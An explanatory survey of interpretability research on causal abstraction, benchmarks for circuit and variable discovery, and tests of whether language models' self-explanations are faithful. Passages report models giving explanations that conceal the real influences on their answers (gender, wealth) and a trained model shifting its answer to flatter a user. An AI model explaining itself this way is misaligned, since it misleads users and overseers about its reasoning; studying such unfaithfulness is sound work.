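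In a small hand-built network, one neuron computes *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub> and another computes *x*<sub>2</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub>, and both replace negative results with zero. If the first two objects match, both neurons are at zero. Otherwise, exactly one is positive. The algorithm's variable "the first pair matches" therefore corresponds to the two neurons being equal, and neither neuron alone is enough to determine it.

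### Finding a variable that many neurons share

Networks that learn from data rarely hold each variable of a causal model in its own neuron. Suppose one neuron holds *a* + *b* + *c*, another holds *a* + *b* − *c*, and the network outputs the first neuron's value. Neither neuron holds *a* + *b*, but half the sum of their values is *a* + *b*, and half the difference is *c*.

For the base input (1, 2, 3), the neurons have values 6 and 0, so the half-sum and half-difference are both 3. For the donor input (4, 5, 6), the values are 15 and 3, so the half-sum is 9. The researcher replaces the base's half-sum with 9, keeps its half-difference of 3, and converts back to neuron values of 12 and 6. The network then outputs 12, as the hypothesis predicts. If she had copied the donor's first neuron value directly, the output would have been 15.

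Taking the half-sum and half-difference amounts to rotating the axes along which one measures the activations, apart from a change of scale. With hundreds of neurons, nobody can guess the right rotation, so researchers learn it with a method called distributed alignment search. The method starts with a random rotation, performs interchange interventions on many pairs of inputs, and adjusts the rotation so that the network's outputs come closer to the algorithm's predictions. The network itself stays the same. The researcher then measures accuracy on other pairs.

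Geiger and colleagues report that researchers in an earlier study applied this method to a network trained on the task with two pairs of objects. Those researchers found no separate groups of neurons that matched the algorithm's variables, but the algorithm fitted after a rotation.

### How well current methods work

Researchers have often tested new interpretability methods in different ways, which makes the results hard to compare. Mueller and colleagues therefore built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has fixed tasks and input pairs and a private test set. Its main tasks are working out who receives something in a sentence about two people, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. It uses language models ranging from GPT-2 small, with 117 million parameters, to the 8-billion-parameter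 version of Llama 3.1, which is still a small model by 2026 standards.

The benchmark has two tracks. One is for methods that look for a circuit, a set of components and connections that carries out a task. To test a circuit *C*, the benchmark keeps it intact and replaces everything else with activations from a donor input. Let *m* be the strength of the model's preference for the right answer over the donor's answer. The circuit's score is then

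*f* = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅))

where *N* is the whole network and ∅ is the network with every component replaced. A score of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the whole network's preference. The benchmark computes *f* for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the connections to all of them, and one of its two summary measures is the average distance from 1.

On this measure, random circuits scored between 0.68 and 0.75, where 0 is best. The best method overall scored between 0.00 and 0.22. It estimates the effect of patching each connection from how sensitive the output is to small changes. Patching every connection, one at a time, was not reliably better. On the sentence task, it scored 0.02 with GPT-2 small but 0.49 with Qwen 2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples for this slow method, and that the effects of removing single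 connections may not predict the effect of removing many together. The same problem arises with the lender who accepts either a high income or high savings, because if an applicant has both, removing either one alone does not change the decision.

The other track is for methods that look for a particular variable of an algorithm. The table gives the interchange intervention accuracy for Llama 3.1 at the best layer, in per cent.

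| Variable | Distributed alignment search | Selected neurons | Sparse autoencoder features | All activations at one place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer, colour questions | 91 | 73 | 65 | 68 |
| Position of the right answer, easier science questions | 84 | 82 | 67 | 72 |
| Continent of a city | 83 | 80 | 72 | 62 |
| Whether to carry the one in addition | 65 | 58 | 55 | 45 |

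A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a very large set of features without supervision and describes activations as combinations of a few of them. These features are popular units of explanation, but in this test they did no better than ordinary neurons. Distributed alignment search did best, but it is the only one of these methods that builds its features to match the algorithm's predictions.

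The last row concerns the addition method children learn at school, which involves carrying the one. For 17 + 25, the model should carry a one and return 42. If a researcher replaces the carry variable with its value from 30 + 47, which has no carry, the model should return 32. Mueller and colleagues found only faint signs of such a variable in Llama 3.1, and in Google's Gemma 2 the results were no better than chance. Either these models do not carry the one, or they represent the carry in a way a rotation cannot reveal.

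### Different algorithms for different inputs

An intermediate score is hard to interpret. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an algorithm that predicts 70 per cent of interventions correctly is mostly right or completely misleading. They answer that a network may be at different stages of a calculation for different inputs. For example, at layer 7, GPT-2 small might already have added *a* and *b* for some triples of numbers but not for others.

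They therefore combine several algorithms into one causal model that uses a different algorithm for each group of inputs. To form the groups, they set a minimum accuracy, such as 95 per cent. They then find the algorithm that covers the most inputs with at least this accuracy, assign those inputs to it, and repeat with the rest. They assign any remaining inputs to the trivial hypothesis, which doesn't include intermediate steps. The strength of the explanation is the share of inputs that informative algorithms cover.

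Requiring more accuracy generally reduces a model's strength, but the reduction is smaller for combined models. On a second task, in which GPT-2 small evaluates logical expressions, single algorithms explained at most about half of the 64 possible inputs with perfect accuracy, while some combinations explained 75 or 88 per cent. When the minimum accuracy was 80 per cent, both single and combined models explained every input.

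These gains come partly from the sorting, since the procedure gives each algorithm the inputs on which it already does well. One could test an explanation such as "The network adds *a* and *b* first when *a* is at most 3" on new inputs. A list of the triples that fit is much less informative, and the procedure does not guarantee that the inputs in a group have anything else in common.

### When every algorithm fits

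Distributed alignment search allows only rotations because many researchers think that networks represent concepts as directions in the space of activations, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis. The definition of causal abstraction contains no such limit. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without it. They proved that any algorithm for a task then fits any network, under five assumptions:

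1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
3. At every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to match the algorithm's steps in order.
5. The network solves the task.

The map that connects the network to the algorithm can be any reversible function. An interchange intervention combines some coordinates from the donor with the rest from the base, and this mixture usually doesn't correspond to any real input. A sufficiently complex map can therefore translate the mixture back into activations that produce the output the algorithm predicts. For the adding network, the map could turn the mixture of (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) into activations that make the network output 12, even if the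 network never computes *a* + *b*.

Sutter and colleagues consider the second and third assumptions the strongest, and note that both can fail. They prove that, if one ignores the rounding of numbers in a computer, the second assumption almost always holds for transformers, the usual design of language models, before training. The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples.

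They therefore ran experiments, starting with a small network that had learned the task with two pairs of objects. With rotations, the algorithm's accuracy fell sharply at the third layer, as in earlier work, which suggested that the intermediate results were no longer accessible there. With a complex map, accuracy was nearly perfect at every layer, so this apparent finding about where the network performs the computation disappeared. The complex map also reached more than 80 per cent accuracy on untrained networks with random weights.

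The results were even starker for language models, which had to work out who receives something in sentences such as one where Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to Juana. Of the Pythia model sizes tested, only the two larger ones learned to do this. Yet with a complex map, an algorithm for the task perfectly fitted models of every size when their weights were still random. After training, it fitted the two smaller models somewhat less well, and they still could not do the task. These experiments go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

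Researchers who allow only rotations may miss variables that the network represents in more complicated ways, but if they allow any map, a good fit is no evidence about how the network computes.

### Limits on the map

One response is to accept the restriction to linear maps where there is reason to think it holds. Geiger and colleagues include such a restriction in their definition, so that a network implements an algorithm only relative to a permitted class of maps. In 2025 they knew of no non-linear representation of a causal variable in a large pretrained language model, although researchers had found such representations in small networks. In the Pythia experiments, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues see why this favours linear maps, but say they cannot formalise the intuition. Linear maps also sometimes scored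 higher than the model itself.

Another limit is to require that the map work on new cases. Sutter and colleagues' complex map had low accuracy on sentences with names that were not in its training data. A map that captured how the model tracks people in a sentence should work whatever their names are. This requirement does not rule out every spurious map, since the maps in the main experiments worked on held-out examples.

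*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) lists three further safeguards. Each variable of the algorithm should have a separate part of the system, the test should penalise maps that ignore real causal influences, and researchers should intervene on several variables at once. The paper says these measures reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

Even a linear map can appear to reveal a variable that a model does not have, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features*. They tested Pythia on a rule that English does not have, under which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "The woman next to the counter are". A competent model should have no variable that follows this rule, but they appeared to find one using a linear map only slightly more flexible than a rotation.

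The map had combined two unrelated directions in the model's activations into one coordinate. One direction reflects the subject's gender, and moving along the other makes a plural verb more or less likely. The first does not normally affect the second, but because the map combined them, copying a donor's gender also pushed the model towards a different verb. Sutter and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature. They prove that a linear map can create one whenever both directions exist and the inputs are far enough apart along the first. A similar theorem with stricter conditions covers rotations.

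Unlike the gender rule, carrying the one is a reasonable hypothesis about addition. The slightly more flexible map succeeded in Llama 3.1 where rotations had failed, and this could have been mistaken for the discovery of the missing carry variable. Sutter and colleagues then ablated the two dimensions the map had found. The model's accuracy at addition fell from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, compared with an average of 99.12 per cent when they ablated random dimensions. Interventions on the two dimensions through the map could control the answer, but the model hardly used those dimensions to add.

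They caution that networks can sometimes compensate for an ablated component, so the small drop is strong evidence but not proof. They also found that ordinary sums with and without a carry lay in different places in the two dimensions, but both were in a region where intervening left the answer unchanged. Only the intervention moved them into regions where the answer rose or fell by ten. For real subject-verb agreement, inputs with singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced the matching verbs.

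Earlier researchers had disagreed about a similar case. Makelov and colleagues described interventions that work through a direction with no effect on the network's output, and called the results illusions. Wu and colleagues replied that using such a direction does not by itself make an explanation unfaithful. Sutter and colleagues instead attribute the fault to combining two directions that the model does not connect.

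In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) also regard a good fit as necessary but not sufficient. They test whether two models use the same algorithm without identifying the algorithm. They make variants of each model by changing components that do not affect its behaviour on the task, and check whether a variant's activations resemble those of the model it came from more than those of the other model. If they do not, the two models probably work in the same way.

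In a test on six known algorithms that check whether a list contains each number exactly once, the method distinguished those that sort the list from those that count. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. The method could let researchers study a small model in place of a large one that works in the same way, but they would still need to identify the components that do not matter and explain the small model.

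### What a successful intervention supports

Joshi and colleagues use refusal as an example. If a layer's activations predict refusal, it does not follow that the layer computes it. Even if overwriting those activations changes how often the model refuses, a researcher cannot conclude that she has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the intervention will work against new ways of getting past the model's safeguards.

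They apply the same standard to common methods. A sparse autoencoder provides one compact description of the activations, but there may be others. Automatically written descriptions of its features show when a feature is active, but not what it does, and can score well even on random structure. Ablating a circuit shows an effect on the evaluated prompts, but other circuits might have the same effect. The available data also limit what anyone can find out. If topic and sentiment always change together in the texts, no analysis of those texts can separate a topic variable from a sentiment variable.

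The number of tests matters as well. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) treats every reported accuracy as an estimate of an average over stated populations of inputs and interventions. Both populations are part of the claim, because an algorithm may pass when each of its variables has a 10 per cent chance of being swapped and fail when the chance is 50 per cent.

If a researcher fixes the number of tests *n* in advance, then with probability 1 − δ the true average lies within

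√(ln(2/δ) / 2*n*)

of the measured one. For 1,000 tests and 95 per cent confidence, this is 4.3 percentage points either way. The guarantee fails if she checks the results as they arrive and stops when they look good, which is a common way to work. Asiaee therefore uses intervals that remain valid however often she looks. The simplest version gives 9.5 points after 1,000 tests. A version that takes account of how much the scores vary needed between 10 and 30 times fewer tests in the paper's experiments.

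A researcher may also want to concentrate on the interventions most likely to fail. Asiaee allows this if the researcher gives less weight to each result the more they oversampled that kind of intervention. The paper applied these methods to circuits in GPT-2 small and found no statistical support for some apparent differences between interpretability methods. However, better statistics cannot reveal a parasite feature, because its high accuracy is real.

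Suppose an engineer overwrites certain activations in a language model, and the model then refuses all 100 harmful prompts she tries. If she drew the prompts at random from a larger collection and did not use them to choose the activations, she can be 95 per cent confident that the edit fails on no more than about 3 per cent of that collection. This bound does not apply to kinds of prompts missing from the collection. To find out whether the model normally relies on those activations to refuse, she would have to ablate them and see whether it stops refusing prompts it used to refuse.

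## Testing the explanations language models give of their own answers

Anyone can ask a language model why it gave an answer, without access to its activations. The reply is usually fluent and sensible, but it may not describe what produced the answer. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74 per cent of the time. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70 per cent of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never gender.

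A language model writes its explanation the same way it writes any other text. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model has no access to the process that produced its answer, and that its tendency to agree with users makes its explanations more convincing to them. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer, so the model may explain a decision it would not otherwise have made.

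### Turning an explanation into a prediction

Researchers don't know a model's real reasons for an answer, so they can't compare its explanation with them directly. But most explanations imply something about what the model would do with a different input, and anyone who can run the model can test that prediction.

Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a language model, which refuses the applicant and says that her savings of 25,000 were too low. One test is to raise the savings figure and see whether the decision changes, using a new conversation so that the earlier refusal doesn't influence the model's answer. Another test is to ask a reader to predict the model's decisions on similar applicants, with and without the explanation. An informative explanation should make the predictions more accurate, a property researchers call counterfactual simulatability.

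Both tests examine how the model responds to inputs, not its intermediate steps, so neither could tell the two lending programs from earlier apart.

In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) ran early checks of this kind. They found that faithfulness depended on the model, the task and the type of explanation, and concluded that people should not trust self-explanations in general.

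### Asking a model to change its own answer

A model can also write a nearest counterfactual explanation of its own answer, for example by telling a doctor that it would have predicted a low risk of heart disease if the patient's blood pressure had been 110. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested such explanations from seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The models had to predict whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars from age and education, whether a house cost more than 1.5 million dollars from its size and numbers of rooms and floors, and whether a patient had heart disease from age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol.

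Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, so the researchers could collect a model's answer to every one and identify the smallest change that would reverse each answer. They measured how much larger the model's own edit was than this smallest change, on a scale where 1 is the distance between opposite extremes of the data.

When asked only for an edit that would change the answer, the models usually gave one that worked but was far larger than necessary. For house prices, o3 often turned a cheaper house into the largest one available, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. This is like telling the loan applicant that she would have been approved with an income of a million, which is true but reveals almost nothing about where the threshold lies.

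When they asked for the smallest edit that would work, the models usually changed too little. On the income task, the average share of edits that changed the answer fell from 97 to 36 per cent. The figures for o3 show both problems:

| Task | Excess distance, any edit | Smallest change found, any edit | Excess distance, smallest edit requested | Smallest change found, smallest edit requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
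| Income | 0.16 | 4% | 0.02 | 26% |
| House prices | 0.42 | 0% | 0.01 | 24% |
| Heart disease | 0.50 | 0% | 0.02 | 18% |

The excess distances cover only edits that worked. All of o3's edits worked in the first setting, but only around 40 per cent did in the second. No model on any task reliably found edits that were both effective and small. These models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so newer ones may do better.

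### Why larger models did better in a later study

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten open-weight models, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, to judge whether a film review was positive or negative and, in a separate task, whether one sentence followed from another. Each model then had to edit the text as little as possible so that its own answer would change.

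Model size mattered most. In the Llama family, the share of edited film reviews that changed the model's answer rose from 4 per cent for the smallest model to 89 per cent for the largest. Across all the experiments, each doubling in size was associated with a rise of about 12 percentage points. Larger models were also more likely to edit the words that human annotators had marked as evidence for the answer.

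The wording of the request had less effect. Models did best in 12 of 20 comparisons when the original question and answer stayed in the conversation during the edit. In another version, models had to list the words behind their answer and then change only those. This usually kept the edits closer to the original and to the annotators' evidence. Kalyvas and colleagues say it also made the edits less faithful, but their detailed results are more mixed. On average, about 63 per cent of these edits changed the answer, compared with 62 per cent for the plain request and 65 per cent with the conversation kept. For the three largest Qwen models, the rate was lower than with the plain request on both tasks.

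Both studies found that a model's claim about what would change its answer needs checking. But Mayne and colleagues saw no clear link between a model's general ability and its success, and the models they tested mostly failed when required to keep edits small. The results differ partly because the studies measured different things. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how similar the edited text was to the original, but did not know whether a smaller edit would have worked. In one of their examples, the model changed "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" to "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising", though changing fewer words might have been enough.

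The tasks also require different knowledge. Anyone who reads English can turn a bad review into a good one without knowing anything about the model that will classify it, but finding the smallest change in blood pressure that reverses a prediction requires knowledge of the model's own threshold. The later results therefore show that larger models are better at writing edits that work, but not necessarily that they have more information about their own behavior.

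### What a failed edit shows

If a model's explanation includes the claim that it would predict a low risk at a blood pressure of 110, but it still predicts a high risk when someone tests that value, the claim is false. The rest of the explanation may still be true. For example, the model may correctly identify blood pressure as the most important factor but be unable to find the threshold or edit the input.

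Mayne and colleagues tested whether an unstable threshold or trouble measuring distance could explain the models' failed edits. They reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91 per cent of its failed edits failed under every wording, so an unstable threshold was not the main problem. They also asked the models which of four houses was closest to a given one. The reasoning models were right at least 98 per cent of the time and the others between 58 and 72 per cent. Trouble measuring distance could therefore explain some failures, but not those of o3, which made no mistakes on this test.

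In 30 samples of written reasoning, a version of DeepSeek-R1 never tried to predict its own answer, and often referred to the threshold of some other model. When the researchers told it to predict its own answers, its success rate rose only from 21 to 23 per cent. The stronger models' failures therefore probably reflect poor knowledge of their own behaviour, whereas a model with 1 billion parameters may fail because it cannot rewrite a film review as instructed. Researchers could separate these possibilities by having another program make the edit, so that the model under test only has to say what effect the edit would have.

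Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that even a well-made edit can give misleading results. A model may answer the same question differently each time, or change its answer because someone removed a comma. An edited text may also be so unnatural that the model refuses to respond. Repeating each question many times helps account for random variation in the answers, and comparing the edit with harmless rewordings helps account for sensitivity to trivial changes.

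They also suggest that an explanation is unfaithful if removing the information it cites doesn't change the answer. The lender who accepts either a high income or high savings is a counterexample. Suppose a language model applies this rule to an applicant who has both, and says that it approved her because of her income. Her income is part of the actual cause, but lowering it alone would not change the decision. A tester would have to lower both her income and her savings to discover that her income was part of the cause.

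### Whether explanations help people predict a model

Accurate explanations are of little use if readers cannot apply them to new cases. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested whether 28 volunteers could apply GPT-4's explanations in this way. The volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a related one, such as the same question with "some" in place of "all". They made each prediction first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

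With the explanations, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. Accuracy improved for five of the seven kinds of follow-up question, stayed the same for one and fell for the other. The paper concludes that explanations help people predict the model, but a two-point gain in a study this small could be chance. The rise in confidence is much larger, which is worrying if people use their confidence to decide when to rely on a model.

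The volunteers' comments suggest why the gain was so small. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also answered the new question, but not when the new question changed a condition that the explanation had left out. Persuasive details sometimes misled people. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that the model would call police work dangerous.

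Hong and Roth also used language models as readers. With explanations, the weaker model's accuracy rose by about 31 percentage points and the stronger model's by about 15. But on the questions the volunteers answered, a language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60 per cent of the time. Tests with artificial readers may therefore greatly overstate how much people would learn.

This matters for the most favourable evidence about self-explanations, which comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Five language models, some of them also among the 18, served as readers. The questions came mostly from real records about health, income and employment, and each new case differed from the original in at most two features. They measured the benefit of an explanation as

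(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, an explanation that raises a reader's accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent removes a third of the errors and scores 0.33. Every model's explanations helped on average, with scores from 0.11 to 0.37. Part of the remaining error was unavoidable because the models' answers varied between runs.

The benefit also varied by subject, averaging 0.43 for predicting diabetes but only 0.06 for moral dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should hit. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to drive straight on and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and its explanation cited a preference for not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, its choice changed to swerving into the men. Between 5 and 15 per cent of each model's explanations were so misleading that all five readers made the wrong prediction.

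These results are compatible with the failures in the 2025 study. A model can correctly rank cholesterol as more important than age, which helps a reader predict its answers in many cases, but still fail to identify the cholesterol level that would reverse a particular answer.

### Comparing stated reasons with measured effects

A prediction score shows whether an explanation helps, but not which part of it is wrong. Matton and colleagues therefore compare the reasons a model gives with the causal effects of individual concepts, such as the gender of the nursing candidates.

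They first have a second language model list the concepts in a question and rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. They then collect 50 answers from the model under test to each version. The causal effect of concept *C* in question *x* is

CE(*x*, *C*) = average over altered values *c′* of *D*<sub>KL</sub>( *P*(answer | *x* with *C* = *c′*) ‖ *P*(answer | *x*) )

*P* gives the probability of each possible answer, and *D*<sub>KL</sub>, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The divergence is zero if changing the concept doesn't change the probabilities. The researchers also count how often the model's explanations imply that the concept influenced the answer. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the divergence and this frequency across all the concepts in a question. It is near 1 if the model mostly cites the concepts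 that affect its answer most, and negative if it tends to cite those that affect it least.

Fifty answers per version give only rough estimates for a single question. The method therefore combines evidence across questions, on the assumption that related concepts have effects of similar size.

In one test, GPT-4o read about a rich man checking the oven temperature at a bake sale and a low-income man asking for help with measurements, and had to say who was generally incompetent. It nearly always answered that this was impossible to determine. Its explanations always cited what the men were doing, which had an effect of only 0.03 on its answers, and never mentioned their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. When Matton and colleagues removed any mention of wealth, GPT-4o often chose the man who had asked for help. They infer that its safety training makes it avoid judging people when a question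 mentions their social identity, and that its explanations hide this.

On 30 questions about social stereotypes, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56, but the estimates were too uncertain to rank the models with confidence. On 30 medical questions, the scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.50. A model can score high even when its explanations have a serious omission. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on the bake sale question, although its explanations hardly ever mentioned wealth, which had a substantial effect on its answers.

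The method assumes that someone can change each concept without affecting the others. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail when concepts are correlated, and suggest changing several at once.

### Training models to explain themselves

If researchers can measure faithfulness, they can also reward it in training. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded faithfulness in the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. They added hints to questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, and recorded whether the model changed its answer when they removed the hint. A second model read the reasoning and predicted the answer without the hint. Training rewarded reasoning that led to correct predictions. When the reasoning led to a wrong prediction, the model rewrote it to state the hint's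 influence, and Hase and Potts added successful rewrites to the training data.

In one set of questions, the reader could detect a hint's influence in 87 per cent of cases, up from 12 per cent, with false alarms below 3 per cent. The trained model still sometimes followed hints. When a user said that eating her husband's doughnut was no big deal, the model first reasoned that this was wrong, then wrote that it would adjust its answer to match her opinion.

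The improvement was much smaller, about 2 percentage points, for more varied changes to the questions. In two of four datasets, even this came from answers becoming easier to predict without the reasoning. Training also helped little with hints that an answer was wrong. *Self-CTRL* (2026), which also uses a reader's predictions as a training signal, gives an example of why a predictable model may not be useful. A model that refused every request containing the word "bomb", and no others, would be easy to explain but not very helpful.

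Training can also change the behaviour that the explanations are supposed to describe. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained a model on explanations of its original behaviour while penalising it for drifting from that behaviour. The model still drifted somewhat, and where its old and new behaviour called for different explanations, its explanations matched the new behaviour in 79 per cent of cases for hints in multiple-choice questions and 63 per cent for refusals. Without the penalty, its explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

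They also copied activations between inputs. In the model trained with the penalty, copies that shifted the answer tended to shift the explanation in the same direction (a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without it). This suggests that answers and explanations share more computation in the model trained with the penalty, although the researchers do not claim that the model is aware of its own reasoning.

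Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations without planted hints. In 26 of 30 responses, for example, Google's Gemma 3 misdescribed the range of numbers a short program could return. When an automated investigator renamed the program's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 responses contained the mistake. The researchers used thousands of such experiments to train two models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour.

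The models improved on conversations from a different source and on planted hints they had not seen in training. Training them to write open-ended explanations worked less well. These explanations helped weak readers predict the models' behaviour but misled strong ones with specific, confident claims that were often wrong. This limitation is serious because a user who asks "why?" usually has no particular edit in mind and needs the model to suggest what mattered.

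Researchers disagree about whether models have any special knowledge of themselves. In the 2026 study of 18 models, Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations helped readers slightly more than another model's explanations of the same answer, with a difference in score of 0.02 to 0.04. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models on records of their own and each other's behaviour, and found that each could predict the other as well as the other could predict itself. The outside models in the first study had not trained on such records, which may explain the different results. If so, someone with enough records of a model's behaviour could train another model to predict its responses, and the predictions might be as accurate as the model's own.

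## Why a good explanation depends on who is asking

A faithful explanation can still be useless to the person who asked for it. Suppose the bank truthfully tells the loan applicant that it would have approved her if she had earned 85,000. If her employer has frozen her salary but she could save another 5,000 within a few months, she needs an explanation based on her savings instead. The bank's explanation is static, meaning that it stays the same whatever the applicant knows or asks next. The content of an interactive explanation depends on what the user asks, answers or does.

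The argument for interactive explanations has four premises:

1. An outcome has many true causes.
2. Which of them is worth citing depends on what the person asking knows and wants.
3. The explainer does not know this beforehand.
4. An exchange with that person reveals it at an acceptable cost.

If all four are true, an explainer does better to hold a conversation than to issue one text for everybody.

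Few people dispute that outcomes have many causes. In *Causal Explanation*, the philosopher David Lewis (1986) describes a car crash caused by the combination of an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an oncoming car. Each of these has its own causes, so the crash's history also includes the driver's upbringing, his grandmother's birth and the availability of petrol. If one person says that the tyre was the cause and another says that it was the drink, Lewis thinks they agree about the history and differ only over which part matters for their purposes. That might be the part they can put right or the part they can blame someone for. The bank's rule has just two inputs, the applicant's income and savings, but these have long histories too.

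### How an answer changes what the listener does

Philosophers have long said, mostly informally, that a good explanation suits its audience. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* turns the idea into a mathematical model of a conversation. Its main example also appears in a shorter paper by Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation*.

A thatched house burns down during a drought. Bob, who lives nearby under a thatched roof of his own, asks Alice why the house caught fire. He knows about the thatch and the drought, but not whether either of them causes fires. He considers four possibilities equally likely, and assumes that whatever caused this fire could cause one at his house. He would like to replace his roof if thatch causes fires, and otherwise to avoid the expense. The pay-offs are:

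| Bob's choice | Only thatch causes fires | Only drought causes fires | A fire takes both | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the roof | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep the roof | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

In fact, a fire takes both a thatched roof and a drought, and Alice knows this. She can truthfully say "because the roof was thatched" or "because there was a drought", since a "because" statement in this model is true whenever the fact it cites is an actual cause of the outcome. The model works with any definition of actual cause that counts both factors as causes when either alone would have been enough.

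The calculation starts with a *literal listener*, who believes what he hears and reads nothing more into it. Let *w* be a causal situation, meaning a causal model together with values for its outside factors, and let *m* be the message. After hearing *m*, the literal listener's belief in *w* is

*P*<sub>0</sub>(*w* | *m*) ∝ Prior(*w*) × True(*m*, *w*)

Prior(*w*) is the probability Bob gave to *w* beforehand, and True(*m*, *w*) is 1 if the message is true in *w* and 0 if it is false. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so he rescales the results to add up to 1. If Alice cites the thatch, Bob rules out the possibility that only drought causes fires and gives each of the other three a probability of one third. If she cites the drought, he rules out the possibility that only thatch causes them. The two answers are equally informative, because each eliminates one of four equally likely possibilities.

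They are not equally useful. The probability that the literal listener takes action *a* is

π<sub>0</sub>(*a* | *m*) ∝ exp( β<sub>*L*</sub> × Σ<sub>*w*</sub> *P*<sub>0</sub>(*w* | *m*) × *R*(*a*, *w*) )

where *R*(*a*, *w*) is the pay-off of the action in situation *w*, the sum is the pay-off he expects, and exp(*z*) is the number *e* raised to the power *z*. The number β<sub>*L*</sub> measures how reliably he picks the better option. At zero he chooses at random, and as it grows he comes closer to always choosing the best. With β<sub>*L*</sub> set to 1, Bob behaves as follows:

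| What Bob hears | Pay-off he expects from keeping the roof | Chance that he replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1/2 | 62% |
| "Because the roof was thatched" | −1 | 73% |
| "Because there was a drought" | −1/3 | 58% |

Hearing about the drought makes Bob slightly less likely to replace a dangerous roof than hearing nothing at all, although the answer is true.

The *speaker* anticipates this. For her, the usefulness of a message is the pay-off the listener can expect in the situation that really holds:

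*U*(*m*, *w*) = Σ<sub>*a*</sub> π<sub>0</sub>(*a* | *m*) × *R*(*a*, *w*)

She chooses among her possible messages with probability

*P*<sub>*S*</sub>(*m* | *w*) ∝ exp( β<sub>*S*</sub> × [*U*(*m*, *w*) − Cost(*m*)] )

Here β<sub>*S*</sub> measures how reliably she picks the best message, and Cost(*m*) is the effort of producing and understanding it. Alice's two answers are equally short, so she should cite the thatch.

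Finally, a *pragmatic listener* asks himself why the speaker chose that message over the others:

*P*<sub>*L*</sub>(*w* | *m*) ∝ Prior(*w*) × *P*<sub>*S*</sub>(*m* | *w*)

If Bob knows that Alice always gives the most useful answer, then on hearing about the drought he concludes that thatch had nothing to do with the fire, because she would otherwise have mentioned it. The goodness of an explanation is the improvement in this listener's expected pay-off compared with hearing nothing:

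Goodness(*m*, *w*) = Σ<sub>*a*</sub> π<sub>*L*</sub>(*a* | *m*) × *R*(*a*, *w*) − Σ<sub>*a*</sub> π<sub>Prior</sub>(*a*) × *R*(*a*, *w*)

The symbol π<sub>Prior</sub> stands for the pragmatic listener's choices before hearing the message, and π<sub>*L*</sub> stands for the listener's choices after hearing it. With the numbers above, citing the thatch has a goodness of 0.11 and citing the drought has a goodness of −0.35.

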